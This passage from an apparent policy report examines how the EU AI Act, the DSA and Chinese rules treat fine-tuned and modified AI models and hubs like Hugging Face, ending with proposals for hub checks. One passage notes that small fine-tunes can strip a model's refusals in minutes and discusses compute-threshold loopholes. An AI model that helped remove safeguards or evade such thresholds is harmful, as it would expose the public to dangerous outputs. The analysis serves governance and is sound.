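6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens uses one 50,000th of the threshold compute. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so only the token counts differ, and the developer would need more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. LoRA uses even less compute because it skips most of the work of adjusting the frozen weights.

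The table applies the rule to derivatives from earlier sections. The second row assumes that Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it has published for the Qwen3 family.

| Change | Computation used | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 times too small |
| Training Qwen3-8B-Base on 63 billion tokens of Thai | 3.0 × 10²¹ | About 190 times too small |
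| Merging, quantizing or writing instructions for a custom GPT | Usually no training | Far below it |
| Making Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 | About three times the base model's | About nine times over |

Composer 2 exceeds the guidelines' threshold only if Lee Robinson was right that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. In that case, Cursor appears to be the provider of a new model, unlike almost everyone who publishes fine-tunes on the Hub. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

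A modifier who can't find or estimate the original model's training computation uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For the 8-billion-weight model, the fixed threshold is about a seventh of the one based on its actual training computation. A base model developer who keeps its training details secret can therefore make its customers count as providers after less modification.

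### What the threshold spares and misses

The rule's threshold spares many people pointless paperwork. Without it, someone who taught a small model to write in the style of a favourite novelist might have to publish a copyright policy. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission presents this as a way to support innovation and expects most fine-tuning to be exempt from the provider's duties.

The Commission is probably right that a modification using a third of the original computation changes a model a lot. But a small modification can too, since as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's refusals. If each example has 500 tokens, one pass through them with the 8-billion-weight model takes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or one hundred-millionth of the threshold. Deliberately removing refusals can also take only a few minutes.

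In principle, the broader test could still apply to such changes, since one third is only an indicative figure and a model without refusals may pose a significantly different systemic risk. But the FAQ weakens this argument by saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. A publisher who removed the refusals from a very capable model could reasonably cite that wording.

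*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative from Hacker and Holweg, who would sort modifications by type. They consider changes such as system prompts, document search and minor fine-tuning insubstantial. Substantial changes include jailbreaking, heavier fine-tuning and training on human or AI feedback. This approach would cover a publisher who deliberately removes a model's refusals, but it might miss a medical fine-tune that loses them by accident, because its publisher would probably describe the training as minor.

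A measured change in behaviour would be a better trigger for safety duties than a count of training operations. A publisher would take on extra duties if the derivative complied with dangerous requests much more often than its base model did. This would need a good test for each field.

#### Chains and merges

The one-third rule also works poorly when several developers modify a model in turn. Suppose three developers each add training that uses 30% as much compute as the original. The last model has had 1.9 times the original training compute, but none of the three developers has reached the one-third threshold. The Commission's rules for modifiers don't specify how to treat such a chain.

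*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) warns about a similar loophole, in which a developer could train a model to just below a legal threshold and then fine-tune it with more compute, also below the threshold. The guidelines partly close this loophole for systemic-risk models by counting the compute used to train any weights that a developer starts from or merges.

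Counting compute cumulatively can leave it unclear who would have to assess a merged model. Suppose someone merges two separately trained models that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations each. The merged model has a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the person who averaged the weights did no training, so the one-third rule wouldn't make them the provider.

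Regulators also depend on developers to report their computation honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical way to verify the figures or to detect training that a developer didn't report. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which is sensible because computation is hard to estimate, but this margin leaves room to dispute whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

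### What a provider has to do

A modifier who does become a provider has lighter duties than the original developer, because most of the modifier's duties cover only the modification. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some duties. The table shows how the duties apply to models without systemic risk.

| Duty | What a modifier must cover | Open-source exemption? |
|---|---|---|
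| Technical documentation for regulators | The modification | Yes |
| Information for developers who build on the model | The modification | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Data used in the modification | No |
| Public summary of training content | Data used in the modification | No |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Applies in full | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a publisher must release the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or, like Meta's licence for Llama, requires an additional licence above a certain number of users. Publishers can restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

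The Commission allows publishers to verify users for security, but it treats collecting personal data for other purposes as a form of payment. A publisher who gates a model on Hugging Face and uses the email addresses of its users for marketing could therefore lose the exemption, even if the model costs nothing.

The exemption leaves a strange gap for derivatives. People who build on a model need documentation more than anything else, but an open-source provider only has to give them basic information on use. The Commission reasons that openness already provides transparency, which is true of the architecture, but a model's weights don't show which tests it failed.

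#### Systemic-risk models

Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt them from any of their obligations. If someone modifies such a model enough to become the provider of the modified version, the Commission presumes that this version also poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission.

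This could matter for Composer 2. If the base model was a quarter of the total, any base that took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations would put the finished model above 10²⁵. Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2, an earlier version of the base, are 32 billion weights active at a time and 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. These numbers are rough, and Cursor's accounting may differ, but a company can apparently reach the top tier of the Act without training a model from scratch.

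#### High-risk uses

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, however little computation the modification uses. A lender that used only 1,035 training examples to adapt the loan model described earlier could therefore be responsible for it as its provider.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. Providers must also declare the accuracy users can expect. The paper argues that they should test the whole training procedure, because testing one version doesn't show how the next will perform. It finds that a full audit of small fine-tunes like its own takes minutes to hours of computing.

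These rules fill part of the gap left by the one-third rule, but they depend on how a model is used, and a model on a hub may have no declared use. *Beyond Training* (2026), citing the researcher Kontosis, notes that the Act puts duties on the original developers of general-purpose models but leaves largely unresolved who is responsible for harm during later use.

### Enforcement since August 2026

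The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to fix or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each of them examined one model every working day, the 3 million on the Hub would take more than 300 years. The office will obviously concentrate on the largest developers, and so far it has. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. The details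 of how it will impose fines were still in draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

People who make derivatives can also use the new powers by complaining to the AI Office, through a special channel, if their base model came without the required documentation (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This could be the most useful part of the Act for them, because often only the original developer knows how the model was trained.

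The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in June 2026, postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay gives the loan model's provider another year to meet the high-risk requirements.

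#### How publishers have reacted

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs that publishers on Hugging Face were responding to the Act. They searched about 4.2 million model, dataset and Space cards, over a million discussions and more than 70 million descriptions of file changes, collected about a month after enforcement began. After they had removed false matches, just over 1,500 records mentioned the Act. (Many of the false matches came from "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.)

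In most of the relevant model cards, publishers either claimed to comply or assigned responsibility to someone else, often the user. Some claimed exemption, saying their model wasn't general-purpose. Publishers wrote much more about who was responsible than about what they had done to comply.

The study counted only English text that named the Act, so it would miss a publisher who wrote a good training summary without mentioning the law. Most fine-tuners have no duties under the one-third rule, so failure to mention the Act isn't evidence of widespread lawbreaking. But a user who reads that responsibility lies "with the user" learns nothing about whether the model is safe.

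### What the EU asks of a hub

A hub's own duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which treats a hub as a host. A host isn't liable for illegal content that users upload as long as it doesn't know about the content and removes it quickly once it does. Governments can't require it to monitor everything it stores.

The host must let people report illegal content, decide on their reports and explain any removal to the uploader. It must also enforce its own rules consistently. Online platforms above a certain size must also offer appeals and, after a warning, suspend users who frequently upload obviously illegal material. The suspension requirement could apply to the few accounts that uploaded many of the models of real people on Hugging Face.

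The strictest duties, including yearly risk assessments and outside audits, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, noted that GitHub claimed only 11 to 12 million and that Hugging Face was probably much smaller. A threshold based on user numbers suits model hubs badly because most of the people a model affects never visit the hub, whereas the people who see a post on a social network are users of the site.

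#### Reporting a model

A report makes a host responsible only if a careful operator could recognise the problem without a detailed legal examination. A moderator can often recognise a stolen photograph in seconds, but checking a model may require running it, and the result may depend on the prompt.

It also isn't always clear what would make a model illegal. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model that readily reproduces illegal material from its training data is much like a compressed copy of that material, so a hub that ignored a report about it could be liable. Researchers found that GPT-J, an early open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. But a model that merely doesn't refuse harmful requests usually contains nothing illegal, and the DSA gives nobody a right to have it removed.

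The AI Act doesn't make a hub responsible for the models it hosts, because the hub is neither their developer nor their user. Gorwa and Veale considered whether a hub might count as a "distributor", like a shop that sells a product, but found that this would conflict with the protection other EU law gives hosts. Regulators can still use general product-safety rules to order a hub to take a model down.

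### China's approach

China regulates services offered to the public more than it regulates models. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before it launches a service that could influence public opinion. A company that only connects its product to a model that has already completed this process can usually register with its local internet regulator instead, which is quicker.

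At the end of 2024, the national regulator reported 302 filed services and 105 registered applications. A travel company that adds a chatbot by calling a filed model would count as a registered application. If it fine-tuned its own copy of the model first, it would probably need a filing, even if it did very little training.

Filing a model involves testing its answers. A technical standard from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and for at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. It also limited how often a model could refuse harmless questions, and called for companies that build on someone else's base model to use one that has been filed.

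The EU and China regulate different derivatives. Under the EU's one-third rule, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens creates no provider duties, while in China it can lead to a new round of tests if the resulting model is used in a public service. A Chinese developer who only uploads the weights to a hub may avoid those tests, because the Measures exclude development that doesn't involve a service to the Chinese public, whereas in the EU the upload alone can count as placing a model on the market.

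China's approach is better at catching accidental damage to safeguards, because a regulator can see test results from the modified version. Its serious drawback is that the tests also cover political content the government wants to suppress, so a company can fail for allowing speech that would be lawful elsewhere.

### Proposals for better checks

Gorwa and Veale begin with a model that few of these rules would have covered. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a notorious 4chan message board, used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no policy for this. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model up with more warnings and without the web demo, but staff eventually blocked all access. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, so even the base model would fall below the Commission's threshold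 for a general-purpose model.

Seven proposals could give hubs something better than improvisation. The table shows who would pay for each one and the easiest way around it.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | The hub, and publishers who have to wait | Change the model after approval |
| Review above a download threshold | The hub, and popular publishers | Spread copies over many accounts |
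| Verified publishers | Publishers, and the hub that checks them | Take over a verified account |
| Mandatory lineage records | Publishers | Leave out the parent model |
| Recall notices | The hub, and developers who must replace a model | Keep running an old copy |
| Shared takedown lists | The hubs that take part | Alter the file slightly |
| Host liability | The hub, and publishers whose lawful models it removes | Use a host abroad or a peer-to-peer network |

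#### Review before listing

OpenAI reviews plugins before listing them, and some software archives do the same. CRAN, the main archive for the statistics language R, checks every new package before publication. It has accumulated a little over 20,000 packages since 1997. The Hub gains about that many repositories in eight or nine days.

Full human review would therefore end open publishing on Hugging Face in its current form. Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs cannot and should not try to analyse every model for every harm. Automatic checks before listing are much more realistic, and could catch a trojan at the end of a file or a licence that contradicts the parent model's. The hub would have to repeat these checks after every change to catch poisoned templates like Mir2k's.

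#### Review above a download threshold

A threshold would direct reviewers to the models that people use. PyPI, the main registry for Python software, tried a version of this in 2022, when it labelled the most downloaded 1% of projects as critical and required their maintainers to use two-factor login. The maintainer of one package, atomicwrites, objected to the extra demand on volunteers, then deleted the package and uploaded it again to lose the label. This removed old versions that other people's software depended on.

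PyPI later extended its two-factor login requirement to everyone despite the objection. But setting up a login takes minutes, while a safety review of a model could take days. A hub that asked hobbyists to pay for a review would probably lose many of them, so it would have to pay most of the cost itself.

A threshold also allows some harm before review. If Hugging Face had reviewed every model at 200 downloads, it would have reviewed Mir2k's two models after a combined 400 downloads instead of nearly 2,000. The three from timdedid averaged about 160 downloads each and might have escaped review. A lower threshold for models that are already high-risk, such as modified versions of the most capable base models, would make more sense than a single threshold for all models.

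#### Verified publishers

Verification would help most against counterfeits, such as the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The DSA already requires online marketplaces to collect identity details from businesses that sell to consumers. Gorwa and Veale, however, consider linking ordinary accounts to real identities difficult and potentially problematic. Many hobbyists have good reasons to publish under pseudonyms, and unchecked contact details add little.

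Attackers can also publish malware through a verified account. In September 2025 they tricked a trusted maintainer on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, into giving up a login, then published malicious versions of packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. A badge next to the maintainer's name would have made those versions look safer. Signing releases with a key kept outside the registry would have made the attack harder.

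#### Mandatory lineage records

Requiring publishers to name the parent model would take them very little effort, since the Hub already has a field for it. It would make licence conflicts easier to find and let users see which base model they were getting. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend automated checks and documentation templates, and both could easily include a required parent field.

Companies that want their models to look original have the most reason to resist a rule requiring publishers on hubs to name their base model. Such a rule wouldn't have made Cursor name Kimi, because Cursor sold Composer 2 through its own product. On a hub, comparing weights could expose many false entries, and a required field would prompt publishers who had forgotten to fill it in.

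From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a list of the software components in their products. A similar duty for models could apply to everyone who publishes commercially, whether or not they used a third of the computation used to train the original model. Recording the parent model's name is too small a burden to justify exemptions.

#### Recall notices

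With lineage records, a hub could warn everyone who had built on a faulty model, as well as any program that downloaded it. The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model. In a recent open letter, civil society groups asked the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including removal from the market.

Software registries now tend to use warnings rather than deletion. In 2016 a programmer removed a package called left-pad from npm, and thousands of projects stopped building. PyPI now lets maintainers "yank" a faulty version, so that installers skip it unless a user requests that exact version. A hub could do the same with a model whose safeguards had failed, while still deleting malware.

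Developers are slow to act on warnings, though. A severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java component, received heavy publicity in 2021. Three years later, the registry company Sonatype found that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Replacing a model is harder than updating a component, because developers also have to redo their fine-tuning.

#### Shared takedown lists

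If hubs shared the hashes of files they had removed, each could find exact copies, like the one KIberblick found on Ollama. This would take little work and help immediately, at least with malware, which few people would defend. The Open Source Security Foundation already runs a public database of malicious software packages.

Comparing weights could also catch some altered copies, but would take more computing. The main danger of a shared list is that a wrong decision by one hub would spread to all of them. Technology companies have shared hashes of terrorist material since 2017, and civil liberties groups have complained that outsiders can't check what is on their list. A list for models should therefore be public where possible, give a reason for each entry and cover only malware and clearly illegal material.

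#### Host liability

Making hubs liable for harmful models would give them the strongest reason to check models. It would also give them a reason to remove anything doubtful, because they would not be liable for deleting a harmless model. Hugging Face could probably afford lawyers and reviewers, but a small competitor might have to close.

Removal under pressure is already a problem. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face took down satirical models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing a loosely written software licence. They doubt that a hub should enforce arbitrary licences on its own initiative. A hub that faced damages for every mistake would find removal requests even harder to refuse.

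Strict liability could also push publishers towards services that nobody can moderate. One marketplace, Shoggoth, launched in 2023 on a peer-to-peer network designed to resist takedowns. American law, by contrast, protects hosts from liability for most of what users upload, so much of the pressure on them comes from payment companies and journalists.

Under the EU's rule, a host becomes responsible after it receives a good enough report. This is a reasonable compromise if people can write such reports about models. Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" that set out what a complaint should contain. For an image editor, this might be the test picture, the prompt and the result. For a medical fine-tune, it could be the questions asked, the settings used and the base model's answers to the same questions.

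Evidence packs would move some of the work to outside researchers, who often do it unpaid. They would also help publishers, who could repeat the test and show that a complaint was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues had much of this evidence for hundreds of GPTs but no practical way to submit it all. A legal duty to accept well-documented complaints in bulk would be a small burden on a large hub or store, and would make it much harder to ignore problems that others had already found.
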